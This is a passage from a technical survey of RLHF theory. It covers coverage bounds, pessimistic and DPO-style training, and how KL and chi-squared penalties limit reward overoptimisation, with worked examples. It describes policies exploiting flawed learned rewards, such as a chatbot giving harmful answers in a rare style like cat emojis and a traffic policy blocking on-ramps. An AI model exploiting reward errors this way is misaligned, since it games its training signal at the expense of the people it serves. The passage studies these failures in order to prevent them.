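For other smooth reward models, the bound in Zhu and colleagues contains a term that does not vanish however many comparisons people make. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) avoid this term in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by working with reward functions directly instead of their parameters. They take any class F that contains R and keep every function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. They then choose the policy π that maximises the lowest value of J_r(π) − J_r(π_0) over the remaining functions r, where π_0 is a reference behaviour.

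For any comparator π, their coverage coefficient is

C(π) = max over r in F of { [ J_R(π) − J_R(π_0) ] − [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_0) ] } / (root-mean-square error of r's reward differences on the data)

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is how much r undervalues π relative to the reference. A large coefficient means that some function in F could fit the comparisons well and still badly undervalue π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

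J_R(π) − J_R(π̂) ≤ c · C(π) · κ · √( log(N/δ) / n )

where c is a constant and N measures the size of F. For linear rewards, log N is of order d apart from logarithmic factors, which nearly recovers the earlier result.

If the reference is the behaviour that produced one side of each comparison, C(π) is at most the square root of the largest ratio between how often π does something and how often the other side of the data does. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, this limits the best policy's coefficient to √2, and the overrated response C no longer affects the bound. If the comparator is the reference itself, the coefficient is zero, so the trained policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the data, with the same high probability.

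In longer tasks, people compare whole episodes, and Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough. For example, suppose an agent can press a button or leave it alone at each of two steps. Each press is worth either 0.5 or −0.5, but the learner doesn't know which. The agent pressed the button exactly once in every recorded episode, so all comparisons are ties, whatever a press is worth. The data covers pressing and not pressing at both steps, with a per-step coefficient of 2, yet no method can tell whether to press twice or never. Any policy has an expected gap of at least 0.5 in at least one of the two cases.

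The coefficient for whole episodes, C_ep, can be as large as the per-step coefficient raised to the power of the number of steps, as in the earlier example of the 100-token response. Zhan and colleagues prove that the gap can be of order √((C_ep − 1)/n), so a better proof could not remove the dependence on C_ep.

Coverage can be easier to achieve when labellers compare single actions. If they judge each action by the return it leads to when the agent acts optimally afterwards, the bound depends on coverage of states and actions instead of whole episodes. Zhan and colleagues prove this bound without a pessimistic step, but they assume that near-ties between the best action and others are rare. One of the two compared actions must also come from a distribution that includes every possible action, which is easier for a developer to arrange than data that covers every state.

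### A supervised loss as pessimism

Zhan and colleagues note that their search for a policy is computationally hard in general. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the explicit set of rewards with a game between a policy and a model, and *Toward Conservative Planning from Preferences in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes a tractable way to improve cautiously on any reference policy. For language models, *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* arrives at something simpler. Its starting point is the objective

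max over π, min over r, of η · [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r)

Here η is a weight and π_base is a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data. The inner minimum selects a reward under which π scores poorly compared with the baseline, but the loss L(r) limits how far that reward can depart from the labels.

If the class of rewards is convex, the order of the maximum and the minimum can be swapped. For a given r, the best policy π_r is then the familiar one, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). The definition of π_r implies that

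β · log Z_r(x) − r(x, y) = −β · log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Substituting this removes the reward function. What remains, apart from a constant, is a loss for the policy alone:

DPO loss − ηβ · (average of log π(y|x) over responses y from π_base)

The second term is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. Developers can therefore add pessimism to DPO with one extra term and no separate reward model.

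The paper illustrates the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The data consists of a single comparison, in which a beat b. Any policy that never gives b minimises the DPO loss, however it divides probability between a and c, so the policy could give c half the time. Adding the supervised term, which favours a, makes the policy give a every time.

With n comparisons and rewards between 0 and M, the guarantee for the pessimistic objective is

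J_R(π) − J_R(π̂) ≤ [ √6 · (1 + e^M)² · (C(π)² + 1) · √log(N/δ) + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] / (4√n)

The simpler method has a weaker guarantee. Its bound contains the square of the coverage coefficient and the factor (1 + e^M)², which is about 22,000 for M = 5, compared with κ = 150 in the theorem of Zhan and colleagues. The convexity condition holds for linear rewards but usually not for neural networks of a fixed size. In experiments with two series of chat models based on Zephyr-7b, the new loss outperformed plain DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, which are chatbot benchmarks that don't measure the gap.

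### Two-stage training or DPO

DPO treats β · log(π/π_ref) as the reward and fits it to the comparisons. If every policy in the class corresponds to a reward function in F and vice versa, both methods reach the same policy under perfect optimisation. They reach different policies when one of the classes is too small.

Suppose a reward model can score only the length of a response, and a short, a medium and a long response have true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. With equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the best fit rewards length, so two-stage training picks the long response and loses 0.5, however many comparisons it uses. DPO with an unrestricted policy can learn to prefer the medium response. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika et al., 2024) finds a similar pattern for linear rewards and log-linear policies. If the reward class doesn't contain R, two-stage training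 has an extra constant error, while DPO's gap can still shrink with more data if developers adjust β.

The advantage reverses if the policy class is too small instead. Suppose a policy cannot read the prompt and has to choose between A and B. A is better by 5 on 40% of prompts, and B is better by 2 on the rest. A is better by 0.8 on average but wins only 47% of the comparisons, because a difference of 5 produces hardly more wins than a difference of 3. DPO fits a single preference to all the labels, so it favors B. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.05, the trained policy chooses A only 8% of the time and loses 0.74 relative to the best policy in its class. A reward model that reads the prompt can learn both differences, and training the same restricted policy on it leads to A.

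Shi and colleagues show that either two-stage training or DPO can perform better, depending on whether the reward class or the policy class is too small, and how. If both classes are too small in the same way, an online version of DPO, which collects new comparisons of the policy's own responses, can outperform both methods. They also construct a task where the true reward has a sparse structure and two-stage training needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover a good reward.

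This may help to explain why two-stage training often does better with real language models, even though a reward model fitted to the comparisons cannot contain more information than the comparisons themselves. Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, test several explanations and find most support for the idea that, in many tasks, a fairly simple reward model can recognise a good response, but writing one takes a more complex policy. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches through all policies and needs more data to rule out the bad ones. On this account, the advantage of two-stage training should disappear in tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing one.

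### Newer bounds and what they assume

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, aim for a bound that developers can calculate. For each labelled pair, they take the gradient of the fitted reward difference, which describes how the difference would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They form a matrix from these gradients in the same way as S, and let α be its smallest eigenvalue, a measure of how well the data covers the least covered direction. If the reward is linear, their results combine to

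gap(π̂) ≤ (2b²κ/α) · √( 8d · log(2d/δ) / n )

where b limits the length of the gradient of any single reward, and d is now the number of parameters. For smooth nonlinear rewards, the bound is more complicated but still vanishes as n grows, provided that α stays above zero. It also assumes that the model can represent R, that the parameters lie in a small enough region, and that n exceeds an unspecified threshold.

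Unlike the pessimistic bounds, this one applies to ordinary two-stage training, but it requires the data to cover every direction, including those that no good policy uses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is vacuous if α is zero. α is always zero when the model has more parameters than there are comparisons, because n gradients cannot span more than n directions. A reward model with seven billion parameters would need at least seven billion comparisons for α to be nonzero.

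Even for small models, the linear bound is small only when there are very many comparisons. The eigenvalue α is at most 4b²/d and κ is at least 4, so the bound is at least 2d · √( 8d · log(2d/δ) / n ). With 84 parameters and δ = 0.05, bringing it below 1 requires about 150 million comparisons.

Chen and colleagues had more success using α to decide which comparisons to collect. They trained a reward model with 84 parameters for HalfCheetah, the running robot, on 100 comparisons, and it ranked 73% of a larger set correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen to increase α raised it to 96%. A policy trained on the better reward model also came closer to matching one trained on the true reward. The model's output layer had no bias term. A bias term adds the same amount to every reward and cancels from every difference, so it alone would have made α zero.

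*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* studies the error from training on a limited number of prompts. It assumes that the true rewards are available, so its bound leaves out all the errors that comparisons introduce. For linear rewards and a return with a KL penalty, the gap falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, if the features of those prompts gradually cover the features of new ones. Training with T steps of gradient ascent adds a term of order T^(−1/4), so halving that term takes 16 times as many steps. With stochastic gradient ascent, the term is of order T^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many. The analysis also assumes that the feature vectors of all possible responses to a prompt are linearly independent. This requires at least as many features as possible responses, and text has far more possible responses than that.

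*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that start with existing reward models and can collect new comparisons during training. It shows that with a KL penalty, a policy with a small gap also covers the optimal policy well, which fits the earlier identity between the penalised gap and the KL divergence. A policy trained on an imperfect reward model can therefore be a good source of responses for labellers to compare, even if that reward model is not good enough for the final training. The benefit depends on how small the policy's gap is, which the learner has to estimate from comparisons.

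### Putting numbers into the bounds

Most of these bounds contain at least one quantity that nobody can measure for a real language model.

| Bound | Can be calculated | Cannot be calculated, or makes the bound useless |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | S, and the coverage of any comparator whose responses are available | The coverage of π*, and whether the reward is linear in the features |
| Zhan and colleagues | An upper limit on coverage, if the probabilities of responses are known | The exact coefficient, which depends on R, and a usefully small N for a neural network |
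| *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* | The KL divergence between a chosen comparator and π_ref | The same coefficient and N |
| Chen and colleagues | The gradients and α | α is zero for large reward models |
| *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* | The number of prompts and training steps | The true rewards, which the method needs for training |

The linear bound with pessimism comes closest, if a developer freezes a language model and fits only the last layer of the reward model. Suppose this layer has 4,096 features, labellers make 100,000 comparisons, M = 5 and δ = 0.05. Even if C and the coverage coefficient were both 1, the bound on the gap would be 61, although no policy can lose more than 5. Reducing the bound to 0.5 would take about 1.5 billion comparisons.

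The matrix S is still useful for comparing datasets or deciding what to label next, because the constant and κ are the same for every option. A developer can compute z·S⁻¹z for each candidate pair of responses and send labellers the pairs with the highest values, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. In the four-response example, the developer would choose a pair that differs in the invented citation rather than compare responses 1 and 2 again.

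## Low reward error with a large gap, and what penalties change

The bounds so far start from a dataset and limit how much return the policy can lose. Lukas Fluri and colleagues instead ask which datasets guarantee a small gap when the reward model's average error on them is small. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a low enough error guarantees a small gap if the data contains every possible behaviour. But for any fixed error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can stay within that error and still produce a bad policy.

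### Safe data

Fix an error ε and a limit L between 0 and 1. Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution *safe* if the normalised regret of a policy π̂ is below L whenever two conditions hold:

- π̂ is optimal for some learned reward R̂
- the average absolute error of R̂ on the data, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest true rewards, is at most ε

A single reward model that breaks the rule is enough to make the data unsafe, even if training would almost never find it.

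If μ(s, a) is again the share of the data in which action a appears in state s, the data is safe whenever

ε < [ (1 − γ)/√2 ] · [ (max J_R − min J_R) / (max R − min R) ] · min μ(s, a) · L

Returns can vary at most 1/(1 − γ) times as much as single rewards, so the permitted error is at most about 0.71 · L times the share of the rarest state-action pair. In the example with responses A, B and C, the rarest response makes up 1% of the data, so with L = 1 the permitted error is about 0.007. The learned reward that overrates C has an error of 0.065, about nine times as much.

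The formula is slightly too strict here. The smallest average error that makes C look as good as A is 0.01, which comes from raising the reward of C from 0 to 1 and leaving those of A and B correct. The data is therefore safe for any error below 0.01, which is √2 times the formula's limit. Fluri and colleagues show that the formula is never too strict by more than this factor in the worst case.

For text, the permitted error is too small for any test set to confirm. The 100-token response from the earlier coverage example makes up about 10^−30 of the data, so the error would have to be smaller still.

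Without a penalty, Fluri and colleagues can also describe the safe distributions exactly, as those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. In the example with L = 1, the list is short. A policy picks C only if R̂ scores C at least as high as A and B. The cheapest errors with this effect raise C to 1, or move both A and C to 0.8, or lower A and B to 0. The data is safe if each of them would cost more than ε:

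μ(C) > ε

0.8 · μ(C) + 0.2 · μ(A) > ε

μ(A) + 0.8 · μ(B) > ε

The safest dataset by this standard is half A and half C, and it tolerates any error below 0.5. The learned reward that overrates C would have an average error of 0.8 on that dataset, so a developer would notice the problem at once. Labels on bad responses are therefore as useful as labels on good ones, but a developer who samples from a decent model collects few bad responses to label. For real tasks, nobody can write down the inequalities, because they depend on the true reward and on which policies are bad.

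### Rare bad behaviour

A developer who tests a reward model must fix ε in advance. Suppose a policy has regret of at least L, and the state-action pairs it visits make up less than a share ε of the data. For every pair the policy visits, let R̂ be the highest value that R takes anywhere, and let R̂ equal R for all other pairs.

The bad policy now collects the highest possible reward at every step, so it is optimal for R̂. The error is at most the full range of R and occurs in a fraction of the data smaller than ε, so the average error is below ε. The data is therefore unsafe, because R̂ meets the error bound and still makes a bad policy optimal.

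Collecting different data may not help. Suppose 100 policies each have a regret of at least L, and no two ever take the same action in the same state. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one policy has a share of 1% or less. Every possible dataset is therefore unsafe when ε = 0.01, and in general 1/ε such policies are enough.

Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Developers train the reward model to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. A harmful answer can come in many styles, for example in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the data, so wrongly giving it a high reward would hardly affect the measured error. A policy trained on that reward could learn to give harmful answers in that style. If each style counts as a separate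 bad policy, there are enough of them to make every dataset unsafe.

The argument allows R̂ to be any function. A real reward model is a neural network, and if it has learned to penalise harmful answers in ten styles, it may well penalise them in an eleventh. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case analysis ignores which reward models training is likely to produce. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have the cause they analyse. They describe their results as weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes uses.

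### The example with a KL penalty

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to prevent such failures. In the example, suppose we train a policy on the learned reward that overrates C, with the data frequencies as the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the trained policy gives C only 3.6% of the time, and its true return is about 0.88.

Without a penalty the trained model would earn nothing, so the penalty helps a great deal, but the model still does slightly worse than the reference policy, which earns 0.89. The gap to the optimal policy is about 0.12, and the gap in penalised return is about 0.04. The developer would have done better not to train at all, even though the smaller gap looks reassuring.

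Training on the true reward with the same β would produce a policy that earns 0.92, so the penalty alone accounts for 0.08 of the 0.12 gap. Errors in the learned reward account for the other 0.04.

No other value of β solves the problem. As β falls, C's probability rises faster than A's, and the loss from C always exceeds the gain from replacing B with A. The true return approaches 0.89 from below as β grows, so an infinitely strong penalty is best.

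The penalty also gives little protection against a worse reward model with an even smaller average error. Suppose R̂ is correct for A and B but gives C a reward of 4.3. Its average error is only 0.043, but at β = 0.5 the trained policy gives C 90% of the time and its true return is about 0.09. To make a response with reference probability p as likely as all the others together, R̂ has to score it higher than the others by roughly β · log(1/p). This adds about p · β · log(1/p) to the average error, an amount that shrinks almost as fast as p. For p = one in a million and β = 0.5, a score 7 higher is enough, and the average error rises by only 0.000007.

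Fluri and colleagues prove similar results for penalties in general. If the data contains every state-action pair and the reference policy is not already the best policy under the true reward and the penalty, a sufficiently accurate reward model guarantees a policy with less regret than the reference policy. However, data is unsafe if what some worst possible policy does makes up less than ε/(1 + K) of it, where K depends on the task, on L and on the penalty. A stronger penalty can lower this threshold by making K larger, but K is always finite, so data in which that behaviour is rare enough is still unsafe.

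They also prove a version for RLHF, where labellers compare responses from the reference policy. If every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy gives rarely enough, the data is unsafe despite the KL penalty. They expect this condition to hold for language models, which concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses. In the example, about 2% of comparisons involve C, so even a reward model that is completely wrong about C can predict labellers' choices with an average error of at most 0.02.

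### Errors with heavy tails

In these failures, the trained policy gives the bad response most of the time, so the problem is at least visible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a failure in which the KL divergence approaches zero. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

The analysis depends on how often the reference policy gets very large learned rewards. Let F̄(t) be the probability of a learned reward above t. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if F̄(t) falls more slowly than any exponential function, so extremely high values are unusual but not vanishingly rare. For example, a distribution whose tail falls like 1/t³ is heavy-tailed, and the normal distribution is light-tailed.

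Now change the reference policy in one respect. Scale up the probability of all responses with a learned reward above t until they appear a fraction c/t of the time, for some constant c. Each of them earns more than t, so the average learned reward rises by about c or more. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log( 1 / F̄(t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence from the reference policy falls to zero as t grows. For example, suppose c = 10 and F̄(t) = 1/t³. At t = 1,000, the new policy gives extreme responses 1% of the time, and the divergence is 0.15. At t = 100,000, it gives them 0.01% of the time, and the divergence is 0.002. The average learned reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, F̄(t) = e^(−t), the same increase would require a divergence of about 10 however large t is.

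The learned reward can therefore rise without limit while the policy barely changes. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference policy also has almost the same true return, so its gap is about as large as before training, even though its learned reward is high and its KL divergence is low. Kwa and colleagues prove that this also holds for language models that generate text token by token, as long as the reward depends only on the finished text.

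But they also prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the penalty raises the true return without limit. The same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors appears when a developer discards every response whose learned reward is below a high threshold. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the true reward, a very high learned reward almost always comes from a huge error, so the accepted responses are on average no better than the rest.

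Light tails are not enough on their own, however. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4 for responses whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. The errors average zero at every level of true reward. But nearly all the highest scores go to responses from the middle range, so a stricter threshold never raises the average true reward above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but even within this range a better response is more likely to score highly, so the average approaches 1.)

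### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards were approximately normally distributed for the Pythia model and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify. They conclude that the rewards are consistent with light tails, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

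Random sampling rarely finds extreme values, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one had a reward of about 2.2, compared with the chat model's average of about 0.3. It was so unlikely under the chat model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13, while gaining only about 0.02 in average learned reward. The search covered only a small part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it may have missed some that would raise the average more for the same KL divergence.

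A policy with a huge learned reward and almost no KL divergence is also only one possible outcome of training. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence, in which case the true return may rise too. They think the failure is more likely if a developer holds the divergence at a fixed target, because the policy could then produce more extreme responses by letting the quality of its ordinary ones fall.

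A developer can exclude the heavy-tailed case by limiting the learned reward to a fixed range, but this may introduce new errors. For example, the true goal of a stock-trading system is profit, which has heavy tails. A clipped reward would be the same for a very large gain or loss as for one at the limit. Limiting the reward also does not fix the example with C, because all of its rewards lie between 0 and 1.5.

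### A penalty that grows with the ratio

KL divergence is lenient because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If a policy gives a response a million times more often than the reference policy does, the logarithm is only about 14. *Chi-squared divergence* uses the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = average over π of [ d_π(s, a) / d_ref(s, a) − 1 ]

Here d_π and d_ref are the visiting frequencies of the two policies. In the heavy-tailed example, the KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.002 while the chi-squared divergence rose from about 100,000 to about 10 million.

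Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this divergence. They assume that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the behaviour of the reference policy. To compare the rewards, subtract from each its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation, σ_R or σ_R̂. Call the results T for the true reward and P for the learned reward. Then

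P = r · T + √(1 − r²) · N

where N is the part of the learned reward that is uncorrelated with the true one. N has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Training on the learned reward can raise either T or N, and only T is worth anything. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of N under any policy π is at most √χ²(π ‖ π_ref). Averaging the equation over π and solving for T gives the theorem:

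[ J_R(π) − J_R(π_ref) ] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [ J_R̂(π) − J_R̂(π_ref) ] / σ_R̂ − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) ) }

Returns in this formula are averages per step. If the expression in curly brackets is positive, the true return has risen and the gap is smaller than the reference policy's. A better reward model needs a smaller penalty, since the factor √(1 − r²) falls from 0.8 at r = 0.6 to 0.31 at r = 0.95.

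The theorem has no direct counterpart for KL divergence, since a small KL divergence does not limit the average of N. The theorem requires σ_R̂ to be finite. If the learned reward has such a heavy tail that its variance is infinite, the chi-squared divergence needed to exploit it can also fall to zero. Laidlaw and colleagues add that the guaranteed improvement may not be positive for any policy.

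The theorem's correlation requirement is also restrictive. The learned reward that overrates C ranks 96% of pairs correctly, but its correlation with the true reward is −0.08 because one large error on C outweighs the many small differences between A and B. The theorem therefore does not apply, and a chi-squared penalty could not make training worthwhile.

### The two penalties compared

If C is ten times rarer, the correlation rises to 0.79. Suppose the reference policy gives A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, and therefore earns 0.899. The learned rewards are still 0.9, 0.8 and 1.5. The policy that maximises the learned return minus β · χ² is

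π̂(y) = π_ref(y) · max{ 0, (R̂(y) − z) / (2β) }

where z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability thus grows in proportion to its lead over z, whereas with a KL penalty it grows exponentially with the learned reward. The table shows how often each trained policy gives C, and its true return.

| β | C with KL | True return with KL | C with chi-squared | True return with chi-squared |
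|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.907 | 0.2% | 0.904 |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 0.909 | 0.2% | 0.907 |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.595 | 0.4% | 0.921 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 0.000 | 1.2% | 0.973 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.000 | 30% | 0.699 |

With the KL penalty, the policy never achieves more than about 0.909. β has to be small for A to replace B, but then C takes over. With the chi-squared penalty, some values of β let A replace B without C taking over, because C starts out so rare that even a large multiple of its probability is small. The last row shows that C still takes over if β is too small.

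### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in four simulated tasks and one language-model task. Most of the training rewards were written by hand and had a known flaw. In the traffic task, for example, the true reward depends on commuting times, but the policy trains on average speed. Without a penalty, it learns to block the on-ramps of a motorway, which keeps the cars already on it moving while the others wait indefinitely. In the language-model task, the policy trains on a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

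Laidlaw and colleagues applied each penalty either to the policy's actions, as is usual in RLHF, or to its occupancy measure, which also reflects the states those actions lead to. The choice matters in long tasks. For example, an insulin-dosing policy can give slightly too little at every step, so that its actions look almost normal while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The two versions are the same for chatbots that give a single response, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to diverge as language models take on conversations and tasks with many steps.

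The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher values are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
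| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the reference policy. The largest improvements came from penalising occupancy instead of actions. The choice between chi-squared and KL usually mattered less. In glucose control, a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, close to the −47.6 for chi-squared. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states alone gave the best result, −10.24. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs.

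These figures are for the best strength of each penalty, as judged by the true reward. A developer who cannot see the true reward has to choose the strength some other way, so it may matter more that chi-squared and occupancy penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, bring the chi-squared penalty to preference data. Their main argument fits into the three-part equation for the gap. For a language model, define the *average ratio* of a policy as

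C̄(π) = average over π of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

Let ε now be the root-mean-square error of R̂ on responses from π_ref. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the valuation error of any policy π is at most ε · √C̄(π). Suppose π̂ maximises the learned return minus β · C̄. Compared with any other policy π, the three parts of the gap are then limited as follows:

- undervaluation of π: at most ε · √C̄(π)
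- optimisation term: at most β · C̄(π) − β · C̄(π̂)
- overvaluation of π̂: at most ε · √C̄(π̂)

The difficulty in earlier bounds was that C̄(π̂) might be enormous. Here it appears twice, in ε · √C̄(π̂) − β · C̄(π̂), and this difference is at most ε²/(4β) whatever π̂ is. The sum is therefore

J_R(π) − J_R(π̂) ≤ ε · √C̄(π) + β · C̄(π) + ε² / (4β)

The β · C̄(π) term is the loss from too much caution, and the last term is the loss from too little. If β = ε / (2√C̄(π)), the bound is 2ε · √C̄(π), and the only coverage it depends on is the comparator's, as with the pessimistic methods. A KL penalty would replace β · C̄(π̂) with β times the KL divergence, which can be far too small to cancel ε · √C̄(π̂).

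In the example where C has a probability of 0.1%, ε is 0.085. The policy that always gives A has an average ratio of 2, so the recommended β is 0.03 and the bound is 0.24. In the table above, the policy trained with this β has a true return of 0.973, a gap of 0.027.

Huang and colleagues turn the argument into a training method called χPO. DPO fits β · log(π/π_ref) to the comparisons, and χPO fits β · [ π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) ] instead, with a limit on how large the difference between two responses can get. This corresponds to training with both penalties at once. The KL part hardly affects the guarantee, but it keeps every probability above zero, so the reward can still be written in terms of the policy. With n comparisons, rewards between 0 and M, and a suitable β, the gap relative to π is at most of order

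V · e^(2M) · √( C̄(π) · log(N/δ) / n )

where N is the number of policies in the class and V limits the rewards that these policies imply. The exponential factor from the Bradley–Terry model remains. The method also assumes that the class contains the ideal policy for the combined penalty. The best β depends on the comparator's average ratio, and with a β that ignores it, C̄(π) replaces its square root in the bound.

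### What the data cannot reveal

Huang and colleagues use a four-response example to separate avoidable loss from loss that no method can avoid. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two other responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). The fourth response, also worth 0, has the remaining probability.

With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data. No method can then identify the good one, so none can reliably match the best policy. A method can still match the safe response, which the data covers well. But if R̂ confuses the two rare responses, DPO with β below 1/(2 log n) gives the worthless one at least as often as the safe one. χPO with β = 1/√n gives the worthless one at most about 1/√n of the time, which is 1% for n = 10,000.

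DPO can avoid this failure in the simple version. With β = 1/log n and n = 10,000, the trained policy gives the safe response 98% of the time. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to prove that in some tasks no β works. They also show that the same problem can make DPO fail even with the extra supervised term from *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. That paper's guarantee requires a convexity condition that language models don't meet.

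In an experiment, they trained the one-billion-parameter model Pythia-1b to summarise posts from Reddit. GPT-4o judged how often its summaries beat a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO wins | DPO wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

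At the standard setting in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO is much more robust to long training and a weak penalty, partly because the same β restrains the policy more in χPO than in DPO. The best results of the two methods are almost the same, so the main benefit of χPO is that a poor choice of β does less damage. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments rather than the true reward.

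### Data from another source

χPO's guarantee assumes that the compared responses come from the reference policy, so that a large ratio indicates poor coverage. Developers often use existing datasets collected from other models. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that the guarantee can then fail.

In their first example, the initial model gives three responses equally often, but almost all comparisons in the dataset are between the two better ones. The bad response appears in only one comparison and wins it by chance. Because the initial model already gives this response a third of the time, the policy can favour it without moving far from that model. With probability at least 10%, the gap to the best policy in the class exceeds 0.15 for DPO at any β, and for χPO at any β up to 1/3. More comparisons of the same kind do not help.

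Training can also make the policy give a good response less often, if that response appears only once in the data and loses by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case where the initial model is already the best in its class, and training with DPO or χPO still produces a gap above 0.1 at least 10% of the time. Pessimism about poorly covered responses would not prevent this, because the good response is itself poorly covered.

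Their alternative, POWER, penalises a policy for responses that the dataset covers poorly, rather than for distance from the initial model. They prove that it competes with the best policy the data covers. A second technique gives less weight to labels for rarely compared responses, to protect what the initial model already does well. The combined method scored up to 13.0 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 and up to 11.5 points higher on Arena-Hard, another chatbot benchmark.

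### The price of staying close

A penalty depends on how unusual a response is under the reference policy, regardless of whether it is good. Suppose the reference policy finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, and a correct proof is worth 1 while everything else is worth 0. A KL penalty lets the trained policy give the proof most of the time if β is below about 0.07. A chi-squared penalty allows this only if β is below about one millionth. With β that small, the penalty would also let the policy give any equally rare wrong proof that the reward model mistakes for a correct one. Chi-squared penalties are therefore most useful when the reference policy already gives good responses reasonably often.

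In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, the amount of improvement lost to the penalty varied by task. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions recovered about 85% of the difference in true return between the reference policy and the policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it recovered 11%, and even the best penalty recovered only 21%. The penalty prevented a disaster there, but it also kept training from reaching much better policies that were far from the reference policy.

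Rashidinejad and Tian point out that staying close to the initial model can exclude policies that the data covers well. If labellers have compared thousands of responses from a stronger model, a developer has good evidence about those responses, even if the initial model would rarely give them. A penalty based on the initial model does not use that evidence.

Stopping training early involves a similar sacrifice. Karwowski and colleagues assume a known limit on the angle between the learned and true rewards, viewed as directions in the space of occupancy measures. They stop as soon as further training could lower the return under at least one reward within that angle. This provably avoids overoptimisation, but they warn that it can give up quite a lot of reward, and that the angle and the occupancy measures take a lot of computation to find. They recommend it mainly for tasks where avoiding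 a decline in true return matters much more than performing well.

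## Gaps that more feedback does not close

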